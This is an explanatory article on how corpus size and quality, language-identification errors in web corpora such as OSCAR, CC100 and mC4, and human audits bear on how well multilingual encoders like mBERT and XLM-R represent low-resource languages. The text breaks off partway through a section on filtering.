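# Why multilingual language models represent some languages worse than others: corpus size, corpus quality and the effect on speakers

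## Multilingual encoders and the claim about small and noisy corpora

A multilingual encoder is a neural network that converts text in many languages into lists of numbers. Other programs, such as search engines and spam filters, then work with these numbers instead of the text. The two most studied encoders, mBERT and XLM-R, each cover about a hundred languages but work much better for some than for others. The usual explanation is that some languages have little text for a model to learn from, and that this text, mostly collected automatically from the web, is full of errors.

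### Learning from blanks

Encoders learn by filling in blanks. The method comes from BERT, an English encoder that Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google (2018). A program splits the text into subword tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into parts, so "flightless" becomes "flight" plus "less". It then picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the network predicts them from the words on both sides.

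If the program randomly selects "hairy" in the BERT paper's example sentence, "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with a blank marker eight times in ten. One time in ten it substitutes a random word, giving, for example, "my dog is apple", and one time in ten it leaves "hairy" unchanged. In every case the network outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. If "hairy" gets probability p, the penalty is −ln p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The program adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, then moves on to the next batch. BERT was trained for a million such steps.

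Training a model to fill in blanks requires no labels, so raw web text is enough and the quality of that text matters a great deal. BERT was also trained to judge whether one passage follows another, but XLM-R was trained only to fill in blanks.

For the sentence "Hello I'm a ___ model", XLM-R's top predictions are "fashion" at 10.6% and "new" at 8.0%, according to Hugging Face's *XLM-RoBERTa (base-sized model)* page. mBERT's top prediction for the same sentence, on Hugging Face's *BERT multilingual base model (cased)* page, is "model", which repeats the word after the blank.

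People use an encoder mainly for the vector, or list of numbers, that it computes for each token on the way to its guess. This vector is the token's representation. In the smaller version of BERT it has 768 numbers. It depends on context, so "model" gets one vector after "fashion" and a different one after "language". The individual numbers mean little, but it matters which vectors lie near each other, including across languages in a multilingual encoder. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of English "science" lying close to German "Wissenschaft" in XLM-R.

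To get a working product, a developer fine-tunes the pretrained network by training it further on labelled examples of one task. In the spam-detection example in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the developer adds a small output layer and trains the whole network on messages labelled "spam" or "not spam". The new layer needs one weight per label for each position in the vector, which adds 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights to BERT's 110 million. All the other weights start from their pretrained values. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their results this way in at most an hour on one of Google's AI chips, whereas pretraining had taken four days on several.

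Downstream tasks are practical tests such as sorting messages, finding the names in a text or answering a question about a passage. Most of what is known about the quality of representations comes from scores on these tasks, but a score can be low for reasons unrelated to the representations.

### Why one model for a hundred languages

mBERT is Google's multilingual version of BERT. Its training text is Wikipedia in the 104 languages with the largest Wikipedias. XLM-R came from Facebook a year later, when Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, replaced Wikipedia with CC100, a filtered extract in 100 languages from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages.

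CC100 has 55.6 billion tokens of English and 8 million of Oromo, a ratio of about 7,000 to one. Languages are called "low-resource" when they have little digital text or few labelled datasets, however many people speak them. CC100 has almost three times as much Esperanto (157 million tokens) as Hausa (56 million), although Hausa has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa.

The main reason for training one model on all the languages is that some have far more text than others. Conneau and colleagues found that a BERT-style model usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes of text. Oromo has about one hundred, so an Oromo-only encoder would probably fail. A shared model can draw on text in other languages, and this cross-lingual transfer can work surprisingly well. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) fine-tuned mBERT to label parts of speech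 using only Urdu examples, and it then labelled Hindi with 91% accuracy, although the two languages use different scripts. Transfer from English to Japanese was less successful, with 49% accuracy.

Sharing also has a drawback, because a network of fixed size has to divide its weights among more languages as the list grows. When Conneau and colleagues went from 7 languages to 100 without enlarging the network, average accuracy on XNLI fell from 71.8% to 67.7%. (XNLI is a test in 15 languages of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gets 33%.) How well an encoder handles Oromo therefore depends on the Oromo corpus, on whether the training data includes related languages, and on how many languages share the network.

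XLM-R largely replaced mBERT. Its smaller version has the same number of layers and vector length as mBERT, and it scored 66.5% on XNLI in Swahili, compared with 50.4% for mBERT. The gain in English was under four points.

### Encoders in 2026

The chat models that most people now mean by "AI" are decoders, in which each token can draw only on the tokens to its left. This suits a program that writes text one token after another. Encoders read in both directions but cannot hold a conversation, so they fell out of fashion. *MMBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) noted that XLM-R was still the best massively multilingual encoder after six years, and introduced a successor covering more than 1,800 languages. *MrBERT* (Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues, 2026) is a newer family of encoders trained on 35 languages, with a focus on Spanish and Catalan.

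People still use multilingual encoders because they are small, fast and good at classifying text. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, counted 18.6 million downloads of the smaller version of XLM-R in one month of 2026. The cleanest comparison of encoders and decoders is Ettin, a set of both that Weller and colleagues trained in matching sizes on the same data in the same order. According to *NeoMME* (2026), Ettin's encoders did better on classification and search, and its decoders did better on writing.

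Encoders also help select training data for chat models. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, machine-translated about 5 million web documents from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with existing English quality filters. They then trained a small network to predict each score from an encoder's vectors for the original document. They used this filter to keep the top 10% of documents in each language and trained language models on them. XLM-R and Marone and colleagues' newer encoder worked about equally well as the filter's encoder. If an encoder represents a language poorly, a filter like this has less information for judging documents in that language, which could harm even chat models that contain no encoder.

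### The claim

In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) mapped how XLM-R arranges 88 languages in its vector space. In their limitations section, they noted that corpora vary a lot in size and quality, and that a language whose corpus is small and full of errors is "likely to have less-nuanced learned representations" in XLM-R. They did not test this expectation, and they studied only one model. Before the analysis, they also excluded languages with almost no text in OSCAR, the open web corpus that supplied their sample sentences.

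The second half of the same sentence, about "less-representative extracted subspaces", is a separate concern about measurement. If the OSCAR sample for a language is mostly junk, the subspace extracted from it will represent that language poorly even if XLM-R learned the language well.

The expectation is reasonable, given how masked-word training works. A word that turns up once per million tokens would occur about 55,600 times in XLM-R's English text and only eight times in its Oromo text, which is not much to learn a word from. Conneau and colleagues compensated by raising each language's share of the text to the power 0.3 when they sampled training batches. If token counts stand in for the sentence counts they used, that cuts the ratio of English to Oromo from 7,000 to one to about 14 to one. But this repeats each Oromo sentence roughly 500 times as often as an English one, and the word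 still has only eight contexts. If a good part of the "Oromo" text is website menus, or isn't Oromo, the word has even fewer contexts, and the network is trained partly to predict something else.

Still, the claim runs several things together, and they can come apart:

1. Do encoders perform worse on downstream tasks in languages with small and dirty corpora?
2. Do their representations lose fine distinctions of meaning in those languages? ("Less-nuanced" most naturally means this. A model could lose such distinctions and still do fine at spotting names.)
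3. Does the small amount of text cause the loss?
4. Does the dirtiness of the text cause some of it separately, with the amount held fixed?

The effects of corpus size and corpus quality are hard to separate because, as Marone and colleagues observed, languages with less text also tend to have worse text, since there is less to filter. When a language has billions of pages, developers can discard most of them and keep the good ones.

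### What each kind of evidence can show

The easiest way to gather evidence is to score one finished model in many languages. Wu and Dredze did this for mBERT in *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, testing how well it finds names in text in 99 languages. Studies like this often report a Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when the order is identical, −1 when it is reversed and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated. With n items and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks.

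Here is a small example with real figures, the size of five languages' text in CC100 and the XNLI accuracy of the larger XLM-R.

| Language | Tokens (millions) | Rank | XNLI accuracy | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 55,608 | 1 | 89.1% | 1 |
| Russian | 23,408 | 2 | 81.2% | 4 |
| German | 10,297 | 3 | 83.9% | 2 |
| Greek | 4,285 | 4 | 82.9% | 3 |
| Hindi | 1,715 | 5 | 76.9% | 5 |

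The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Five languages are too few to conclude anything from, but the example shows how a comparison can measure a gap between languages without establishing its cause. Russian has more than twice as much text as German but scores lower. Conneau and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on English examples only, and Pires and colleagues found that transfer works best between similar languages, so German probably benefits from its similarity to English, regardless of the size of its corpus. The way a model splits words into tokens also differs by language. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) urges caution about differences between languages in mBERT and XLM-R for such reasons.

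Spearman correlation can compare any two rankings of the same items. Turki and colleagues trained one quality filter on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and another on French, then had both rank the same French documents. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.88.

Inspecting the vectors themselves, for instance by checking whether an encoder gives different vectors to two senses of a word, provides the most direct evidence of lost distinctions. However, it requires sample text, so it runs into the problem in the second half of Chang and colleagues' sentence. It may also miss a distinction that is present in a form the method doesn't detect. And finding a blurred vector doesn't show whether too little text or bad text caused the blurring.

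To find causes, researchers have to change the training text, retrain the model and compare the results. Even then, they can easily change two things at once. Conneau and colleagues trained a seven-language model of the same design twice, on Wikipedia and on Common Crawl text, and Swahili accuracy on XNLI rose from 60.8% with Wikipedia to 71.2% with Common Crawl. The Common Crawl corpus was much bigger, but it also consisted of web pages instead of encyclopedia articles, so the ten-point gain can't be attributed to quantity alone. Computing power also limits these experiments. XLM-R took 500 graphics processors to train, and researchers who need many training runs mostly use smaller models and a handful of languages, which leaves open how far their results apply to a full-sized encoder with a hundred languages.

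Researchers who test how corpus noise affects a model also need to know how noisy real corpora are, or they may test a level of noise that no real language's corpus has. This requires an audit, in which people who know a language read a sample of its corpus and count how much is usable running text in that language. An audit measures how much of a corpus is unusable, but not how much the unusable text harms the model.

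## How OSCAR and similar web corpora are built

OSCAR is an open collection of web text sorted by language. A team at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, released the first version in 2019. Neither mBERT nor XLM-R was trained on it, but Chang and colleagues took their sample sentences for XLM-R from OSCAR, which comes from the same web archive as CC100. A language can look tiny or dirty in OSCAR because of how OSCAR sorts text, even if CC100 has a fair amount of text in that language.

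### From web pages to one file per language

The raw material is Common Crawl's plain-text files, which hold the text of web pages without the HTML code. In 2018 these files carried no information about language, so a Finnish shop, an English forum and a Thai news site could follow one another in the same file. Ortiz Suárez, Sagot and Romary (2019), in *Asynchronous Pipeline for Processing Huge Corpora on Medium to Low Resource Infrastructures*, started from the November 2018 snapshot, which has more than 20 terabytes of text in over 50,000 files. Their program works line by line:

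1. It drops every line shorter than 100 characters.
2. It guesses the language of each remaining line with fastText, a small and very fast classifier that recognises 176 languages.
3. It adds the line to the file for that language.
4. Once all the files are complete, it deletes repeated lines, so that each line appears only once per language.

The 100-character minimum removes menu and button text, such as the one-word lines "OK" and "Cancel", which are very common in Common Crawl. The Inria team adapted an earlier program that measured length in bytes. A Latin letter takes up one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and a Hindi letter three, so a Hindi line could pass with only 34 letters. The team fixed this by counting characters instead. The rule is still rough, because 100 characters of Chinese hold far more content than 100 characters of English.

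FastText looks up a vector for each word in the line, averages the vectors, and multiplies the average by a table of weights to get one score per language. It then converts the scores to probabilities that add up to 1. Word order has almost no effect on the result. The developers trained it on 400 million tokens of Wikipedia plus sentences from Tatoeba, a website of translated example sentences. The early versions of OSCAR kept a line only if fastText gave its top language a probability of at least 0.8. FastText has no category for unknown languages, so a line in one of the thousands of languages it wasn't trained on either falls below 0.8 and is dropped, or is filed under the wrong language.

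Deleting repeated lines cut the corpus from 6.3 to 3.2 terabytes. Some languages with little text in the corpus lost a much larger share. Maithili, which has over ten million speakers in India and Nepal, went from 69,161 words to 874. Ortiz Suárez and colleagues also shuffled the lines to avoid copyright problems, so nobody can put the original pages back together.

### Labelling whole pages

Inria's second release, OSCAR 21.09, used a newer crawl and faster software but sorted text in much the same way. The big change came with version 22.01, which labels whole pages. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The program strips short lines from the top and bottom of a page and discards the page if most of its lines are short. FastText still labels each line. The program then picks the language with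 the most text on the page, multiplies the probability of each line in that language by the line's size in bytes, and adds up the results. It divides the total by the size of the whole page, and if the answer is at least 0.6, the page goes into that language's file.

In a made-up example, a page has 8,000 bytes of German and 2,000 bytes of Alemannic (the German dialects of Switzerland and its neighbours), and fastText gives every line a probability of 0.9. German gets 8,000 × 0.9 / 10,000 = 0.72, so the whole page counts as German, including the Alemannic lines. A page in two languages goes into a separate multilingual file only if each language makes up at least a third of it.

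This shrank the Alemannic corpus from 7 megabytes in version 21.09 to 360 kilobytes in 22.01. Meanwhile the German corpus contained about 30 megabytes of lines that fastText had labelled as Alemannic. Some of those lines may be ordinary German that fastText mislabelled, and Abadji and colleagues didn't work out how many. But if people mostly write a language on websites that are in a bigger language, it will lose text in this way.

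Version 22.01 also leaves more decisions to the user. The program attaches warnings to doubtful pages instead of deleting them, for example when a page has five lines or fewer, at least half of its lines are short, it contains too many symbols that aren't letters, or its address is on a list of adult sites. The team also stopped removing duplicates, except in a special English edition, because deleting repeated lines would damage texts such as song lyrics and forum threads. Two researchers who both use OSCAR may therefore train on text of quite different quality.

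The OSCAR project's *OSCAR 23.01* (2023) applies the same approach to a crawl from late 2022. It adds fingerprints for finding near-identical pages and a score that helps users find adult content. In July 2026 the project's home page still announced it as the new release. Larger collections from the project have the same features. *Colossal OSCAR 1* combines ten crawls, and *Community OSCAR*, an unofficial build by volunteers, combines 44 crawls from 2014 to 2024.

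*mOSCAR* (Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues, 2024) is a version of OSCAR that includes images. It uses the HTML of three 2023 crawls to keep images together with the surrounding text, and contains 303 million documents and 1.15 billion images in 163 languages. It identifies languages with Open-LID, which covers 201 languages, instead of fastText's older model, and gives longer passages more weight so that a few English cookie notices don't decide the language of a page. Its filters are much stricter than OSCAR's. One, for documents with too little text, removed 70.6% of the documents that reached it.

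### How uneven the result is

OSCAR 23.01 covers 152 languages. It contains 524 billion words of English, a little under half of the total, but less than a million words each for 54 of the languages. It contains 13 words of Quechua, which millions of people speak in the Andes. Its two documents in Interlingue, an invented language, contain no words.

The small languages have not grown along with the big ones. In this table, the 2019 figures are for the version without repeated lines.

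| Language | Words in OSCAR 2019 | Words in OSCAR 23.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 215.8 billion | 523.9 billion |
| Esperanto | 37.3 million | 67.8 million |
| Malay | 6.0 million | 238,477 |
| Swahili | 1.4 million | 164,459 |
| Sundanese | 20,278 | 258 |
| Quechua | 8,691 | 13 |
| Yoruba | 3,518 | 2,396 |
| Somali | 472 | 51 |

The switch from lines to pages probably explains much of the decline, although the two versions also come from different crawls. A smaller file can be cleaner, since some of the lost text was worthless. The 2019 "Somali" file, for instance, consisted of repeated letters. Even with more crawls, a language can have very little text. Community OSCAR covers 41 crawls but has only an estimated 997 words of Quechua.

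OSCAR's word counts are a poor guide to how much text XLM-R saw in each language, because XLM-R was trained on CC100. For Sundanese, which has more than 30 million speakers in Indonesia, CC100 has 10 million tokens and OSCAR 23.01 has 258 words. Ten million tokens is tiny next to CC100's English corpus, but it is a usable amount of text. Testing XLM-R's Sundanese on OSCAR's text would mean using only about a page of text.

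### CC100, mC4 and the newer corpora

CC100 has more text for small languages partly because Conneau and colleagues used twelve Common Crawl snapshots for every language except English, for which they used one. To filter for quality, they scored every page with a small language model trained on Wikipedia in that page's language and discarded pages that were too unlike Wikipedia. This should work best for languages with a good Wikipedia, since the filter uses it as the standard.

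Google's mC4 draws on far more of the archive (71 snapshots) and identifies languages with CLD3, a small neural network (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021, *Quality at a Glance*). Its filters keep only pages that have at least three lines of 200 characters or more and contain no words from a list of obscenities.

| Corpus | Common Crawl snapshots | Language identifier | Labels applied to | Main filters | Languages |
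| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSCAR 2019 | 1 | fastText | lines | short lines, repeated lines | 166 |
| OSCAR 23.01 | 1 | fastText | pages | short lines at top and bottom, mostly short pages | 152 |
| CC100 | 1 for English, 12 for the rest | fastText and a Facebook model | pages | similarity to Wikipedia | 100 |
| mC4 | 71 | CLD3 | pages | three long lines, obscenity list | 101 |
| mOSCAR | 3 | Open-LID | pages | short pages, near-duplicates, adult and toxic content | 163 |

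Newer corpora are even larger. FineWeb2, which Hugging Face released in December 2024, sorts Common Crawl text into more than a thousand languages using the language identifier GlotLID. HPLT 3.0, which a European research project presented in May 2026, has about 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. The project also trained 57 monolingual encoder-decoder models on it.

### Which models learned from which corpus

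Among the best-known multilingual models, mBERT was trained on Wikipedia, XLM-R on CC100, and Google's mT5 on mC4. Marone and colleagues used FineWeb2 to train their encoder for 1,800 languages.

Researchers have mostly used OSCAR to train models for one language or a group of related ones. Kreutzer and colleagues list studies that used it to train models in 18 languages, such as Arabic, Greek, Hebrew and Romanian. These models include CamemBERT, a French version of BERT, and IndicBERT, which covers eleven Indian languages and English and was trained on OSCAR and other text. The main multilingual model to use OSCAR is BLOOM, a large open decoder model from 2022. OSCAR makes up more than a third of its training text.

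Ortiz Suárez, Romary and Sagot, who created OSCAR, tested it in *A Monolingual Approach to Contextualized Word Embeddings for Mid-Resource Languages* (2020). They trained ELMo, an older type of language model, on OSCAR and separately on Wikipedia in Bulgarian, Catalan, Danish, Finnish and Indonesian. The OSCAR models did better at grammatical analysis in all five languages. In Bulgarian, for example, the OSCAR model correctly identified 93.6% of the grammatical links between words, compared with 92.1% for the Wikipedia model and 92.6% for mBERT.

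They also checked a million words from each corpus against a spelling dictionary. OSCAR had more unknown words than Wikipedia in four of the five languages and fewer in Danish. The difference was usually small, but in Catalan OSCAR had 79,678 unknown words and Wikipedia had 34,919. These results are encouraging for languages of this size, but they are weak evidence about Yoruba or Quechua, because even the smallest of the five OSCAR corpora had 831 million tokens.

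### Why identification fails for rare languages

A language identifier can do very well on a test and still produce a corpus of almost entirely mislabelled text. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) describe trying to collect web text in hundreds of languages at Google. Their identifier for 224 languages had a median F1 of 96.8% on test data. F1, the standard measure for identifiers, combines precision (how much of the text labelled Aymara really is Aymara) with recall (how much of the real Aymara text gets that label). When they ran the identifier on about 100 billion web documents and had people check samples in 17 mostly rare languages, the median precision was 5.5%.

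Part of the gap is simple arithmetic. Suppose a language makes up a share x of the web, the identifier finds a fraction r of its pages, and it wrongly gives the same label to a fraction f of all other pages. Then:

precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

In an example with numbers from Caswell and colleagues, a web of 100 billion pages contains 10,000 in the target language. The language identifier finds 99% of those and mislabels only 0.01% of the other pages as being in that language. The corpus then contains 9,900 correct pages and about 10 million wrong ones, so about one page in a thousand is in the right language.

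With the same identifier, precision rises to about 9% for a language with a million pages on the web and about 91% for one with 100 million. For even half of the 10,000-page language's corpus to be correct, the identifier would have to mislabel no more than about one page in ten million. A test with equal amounts of text in each language can't reveal this problem, because no language in it is rare.

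Language identification mistakes also cluster, so the corpus for a rare language tends to fill with one particular kind of junk. FastText and similar identifiers rely heavily on short sequences of letters. In Oromo, "essa" is one of the most common four-letter sequences, and it also appears in the English word "essay". Half of the sentences in Google's "Oromo" crawl contained "essay" at least three times. Most of the "Chechen" text was Russian with a space between every letter. Identifiers can also confuse a language with a much bigger relative. In formal writing, some sentences are identical in Nigerian Pidgin and English.

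To remove text labelled with the wrong language, Caswell and colleagues used word lists, keeping a sentence only if at least a fifth of its words were on the list for that language. In Oromo this raised precision from 5% to 78% and removed 99% of the crawl. A neural identifier trained partly on the noisy web text worked better for languages such as Bhojpuri that are related to a larger language. Precision for Bhojpuri rose from 4% to 83%. The neural identifier did worse than the word lists on Oromo, with 33% precision, and reached only 16% on Swiss German.

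Cleaning a corpus this way removes a lot of text. Google's team made one dataset that kept as much as possible and another that used the neural identifier to remove errors. Outside the 100 biggest languages, the typical language had 970,000 sentences in the larger dataset and 100,000 in the cleaner one. OSCAR's small corpora are much smaller still, and the 30 smallest had a median size of only about 40 sentences. Caswell and colleagues expected fastText to miss more text in rare languages but make fewer false matches, because its developers had not boosted those languages in its training data.

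The amount and cleanliness of a language's text in a web corpus depend partly on the language's presence on the web and partly on how strictly the developers filtered the text. Stricter filtering makes a corpus cleaner but smaller, so two corpora built from the same crawl can rank the same languages differently on both size and cleanliness. This complicates the claim that small, dirty corpora cause poor representations.

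### How well identifiers work in 2026

Language identifiers now cover far more languages, but they still struggle with web text. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set of 373,230 lines in 109 languages, built with more than eighty volunteers who marked the text in their own languages on real web pages. The team ran eight identifiers on it and on several older test sets.

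GlotLID, the identifier behind FineWeb2, had an average F1 of 96.5% on a set of professionally translated sentences and 68.6% on CommonLID, counting only languages it supports. CLD2, an older program from Google, scored highest on CommonLID at 79.3%, but it covers only 68 of the languages in that set. A newer fastText model than the one OSCAR uses scored 72.6%, and CLD3, the identifier behind mC4, scored 66.2%. The two test sets contain different languages, so GlotLID's lower score on CommonLID isn't purely an effect of messy web text. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *CommonLingua* (2026) lists the newer identifier of the same name, which supports 61 African languages, as the best performer on CommonLID.

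One reason for the weak results is that, for many rare languages, the only text available for training a language identifier is religious, usually the Bible. GlotLID tends to be biased towards religious text when it sorts web pages, so a corpus built with it may be in the right language but contain only religious writing.

General chat models did not do better. On African languages, OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) had an F1 of 66.6% across all test sets combined, compared with 90.6% for GlotLID. Some of the test text came from the Bible, which favours GlotLID. The two were almost level on 76 widely supported languages.

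CommonLID probably makes identifiers look better than they are. The organisers used existing identifiers to find pages for the volunteers to check, so text that every identifier missed never got into the test. It also can't show the effect of a language's rarity, because the mix of languages in the volunteers' lines doesn't match the mix on the web. GlotLID's average false-positive rate over 1,351 languages, on all the test sets combined, was 0.006%, not far below the 0.01% in the illustration above. At 0.006%, more than 99% of the corpus for the 10,000-page language would still be misidentified text.

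## What people found when they read the corpora

Having people read part of a corpus shows what is in it more directly than test scores for language identifiers do. Kreutzer and colleagues published a broad audit of multilingual web corpora in 2021, and most later auditors have followed their method.

### One hundred lines per language

Kreutzer and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers from language-technology research who together were proficient in about 70 languages. The volunteers read samples from five public collections. Two, OSCAR and mC4, hold ordinary text sorted by language. The other three, CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix, are parallel corpora, which pair each sentence with its supposed translation (usually to or from English) and are used to train translation systems.

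For each language, one volunteer read and labelled 100 randomly chosen lines, or the whole file if it was shorter.

| Label | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, natural | text of about five words or more | "Transforming your swimming pool into a pond", with its German translation |
| Correct, short | a single word or short phrase | "movies, dad" |
| Correct, boilerplate | formulaic or automatically generated text | "Reference number: 13634" |
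| Incorrect translation (parallel corpora only) | two sentences in the right languages that don't match | "24 March 2018" paired with the Portuguese for 14 November 2018 |
| Wrong language | real text in some other language | a line of German poetry labelled as English |
| Not language | codes, debris, bare names | "EntryScan 4 _" |

The first three labels make up the "correct" share. Kreutzer and colleagues wanted an upper limit on quality, so they asked the volunteers to judge leniently. A line counted as correct if most of it was in the right language. When none of the volunteers spoke a language, they used dictionaries and web searches. Checking a file took from two minutes to two hours.

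Of the 205 corpora they read, 15 had no correct line at all and 87 were less than half correct.

| Collection | Languages audited | Correct lines | Correct lines, weighted by corpus size | Languages with nothing correct | Languages under half correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCAligned | 65 | 29.3% | 53.5% | 7 | 44 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 23.7% | 50.6% | 1 | 19 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76.1% | 83.0% | 0 | 4 |
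| mC4 | 48 | 72.4% | 92.7% | 0 | 9 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87.2% | 98.7% | 7 | 11 |

Parallel corpora can fail in more ways than monolingual ones, because both sides of each pair must be in the right language and mean the same thing. Two thirds of the WikiMatrix pairs did not match in meaning, probably because Wikipedia articles on the same subject in two languages are often not translations of each other. The OSCAR and mC4 rows matter more for encoders.

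Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately included at least the ten smallest languages in each collection, then added languages for which they had found speakers, so the figure of 87 out of 205 is not an estimate for web corpora in general.

### Two averages for OSCAR

OSCAR was 98.7% correct when its files were weighted by size, but the volunteers found nothing correct in seven of the 51 files they checked: Central Bikol, Chavacano, Cantonese, North Frisian, Somali, Neapolitan and Wu Chinese.

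In the weighted average, each language's share of correct sentences counts in proportion to its number of sentences. English accounts for 43% of the sentences in OSCAR. The seven bad files contain 207 of the collection's roughly 8.4 billion sentences. Replacing all 207 with perfect text would raise the weighted average by about 0.0000025 percentage points.

The 87.2% matches the share of correct lines among the 3,517 that the volunteers read. On that basis, Somali, with 42 lines, counts less than half as much as Basque, with 100. Kreutzer and colleagues describe the figure as an average in which every language counts equally, but seven of the 51 languages scored zero, so such an average could not exceed 86.3% even if every other file were perfect. Averaging the published percentages with equal weight for each language gives about 77%.

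Developers had not noticed these problems partly because a sentence drawn at random from mC4 has a more than 63% chance of being in one of its eight biggest languages, which are all nearly clean. Developers also tended to test on larger languages. CCAligned's developers had people check its matched web pages in six languages and reported precision above 90%, while Kreutzer's volunteers found fewer than half of the sentence pairs correct in 44 of the 65 languages they read.

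### Small corpora are not always dirty

In all five collections, larger files tended to be cleaner. The Spearman correlation between a language's number of sentences and the share that were correct was 0.66 for mC4, 0.53 for CCAligned, 0.49 for WikiMatrix, 0.43 for ParaCrawl and 0.37 for OSCAR. These correlations only loosely support the usual explanation that scarce text and bad text go together.

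Almost all the problems in OSCAR were in files with fewer than 200 lines, though some of these, such as the Sicilian (17 lines), Lower Sorbian (41) and Romansh (47) files, were completely correct. Nearly all the audited files with more than 400 lines were at least 93% correct. The Javanese file had only 2,350 lines, but 97% of them were correct.

Some fairly large mC4 files were of poor quality. The Marathi file has 7.8 million sentences, but 40% of the sample was correct and about half was in another language. In the Luxembourgish file, which has 2.7 million sentences, 17% of the sample was correct and most of the rest wasn't language at all. The Yoruba file, the smallest mC4 file in the audit, was 85% correct.

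A dirty corpus can also hold far more good text than a clean one. For Sundanese, OSCAR was 99% correct and mC4 was 60% correct, but OSCAR had 676 sentences and mC4 had 280,719. Even allowing for its shorter sentences, mC4 had over a hundred times as much usable Sundanese. The percentage of correct text is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to how much a model could learn from a corpus.

The "correct" category also included boilerplate. In OSCAR, 64% of the Minangkabau file was correct, but 58% of the file was boilerplate and only 6% was natural text. The Bihari file was 89% correct but only 21% natural text.

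### Wrong languages and wrong labels

When volunteers found the wrong language, it was often a larger related language, and in other cases one that the language identifier had no category for. Much of the "Shona" in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, another Bantu language, and much of the "Hawaiian" was Twi, an unrelated language from Ghana. Quality was particularly poor for text in the Latin alphabet from languages that normally use another script. The mC4 file for romanised Chinese was 5% correct.

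Newer identifiers make the same mistake with languages missing from their lists. In *AFROSCOPE*, Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2026) trained identifiers on 640 African languages and compared them with existing ones. OpenLID, the identifier behind mOSCAR, doesn't support most of these languages and had an average F1 of 20% on their test. Their best system reached 98%, although the test text came from the same sources as its training data. They also found that religious text makes up 73% of the African-language sentences used to train GlotLID and 95% of those used for another identifier, AfroLID.

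Some corpora contain usable text under the wrong language label. Kreutzer and colleagues found 83 corpora with nonstandard or mistaken language codes, counting those in a sixth collection, JW300, which comes from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. JW300 has 48 files labelled as sign languages that contain text in major spoken languages, mostly English or Spanish, probably because the web pages included videos with sign-language interpretation. OSCAR files Alemannic under the code for a variety of Albanian, as does the Alemannic Wikipedia. A researcher who relied on that code to train an Albanian model would be training it on Swiss German.

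### An earlier look at OSCAR's smallest files

Caswell and colleagues had already read OSCAR's 30 smallest files in 2020. They found nothing in the right language in six of them, the same files as on Kreutzer's list except Cantonese. In the Cantonese file they accepted one line of seven, while Kreutzer's volunteer accepted none. The Interlingue file has 11 lines, and the correct share was 15% in one check and 30% in the other. The two checks are not fully independent, since Caswell and two of the other Google researchers worked on both.

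Caswell and colleagues reported an average precision of "just over 89%" for the 30 files. That figure is the median, and the mean is about 62%. Neither number describes a typical file, because the files tended to be either nearly perfect or worthless.

They also tested whether the word-list check from their own crawl could replace the readers. Across the 30 files, its results agreed well with the readers' judgements (Pearson correlation 0.87). But it passed 69% of the "Wu Chinese" lines, none of which were Wu. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the check relies on single characters, which other Chinese languages also use. In Nahuatl it made the opposite mistake and rejected 70% of a file that was entirely correct, so people still have to read the text in both languages.

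### How much 100 lines can tell

If a volunteer reads n random lines from a file whose true share of correct lines is p, the share they find correct will usually fall within about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. For a half-correct file and 100 lines, that is plus or minus ten percentage points. This is precise enough to separate a file that is 20% correct from one that is 80% correct, but not to rank files that scored 55% and 60%.

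A file can contain correct lines even if a sample of 100 has none. If 3% of a file's lines are correct, a sample that size will miss them all about one time in twenty. CCAligned has 73,022 sentence pairs for Fula, a West African language, and the volunteer found no correct ones in the sample, but the file could still hold around 2,000. This uncertainty doesn't apply to the seven bad OSCAR files, because they were all shorter than 100 lines and the volunteers read every line.

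Only one person judged each line, and that person often didn't speak the language. To test whether this mattered, Kreutzer and colleagues had non-speakers relabel some of the lines that proficient speakers had judged. On OSCAR samples, the two groups gave the same label 98% of the time. On CCAligned, they agreed 66% of the time with all six labels and 79% with just two, correct and incorrect. So non-speakers were good at spotting junk but worse at judging translations.

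None of the five collections is CC100, the corpus used to train XLM-R. Caswell and colleagues looked briefly at small-language files from CCNet, the process Facebook used to build CC100, and saw the same kinds of noise as in their own crawl, but they gave no percentages.

Kreutzer and colleagues had only a rough correlation between their scores and the output of one translation system as evidence of how the bad lines affect a model.

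### What filtering costs

Kreutzer and colleagues tested whether a better language identifier could clean up a corpus by filtering CCAligned and checking the results against the volunteers' labels. CLD3, which Google had used for mC4, had an average precision of only 40.6%. They then trained a neural identifier like the one Caswell and colleagues had built and applied it to the files that were less than half correct.

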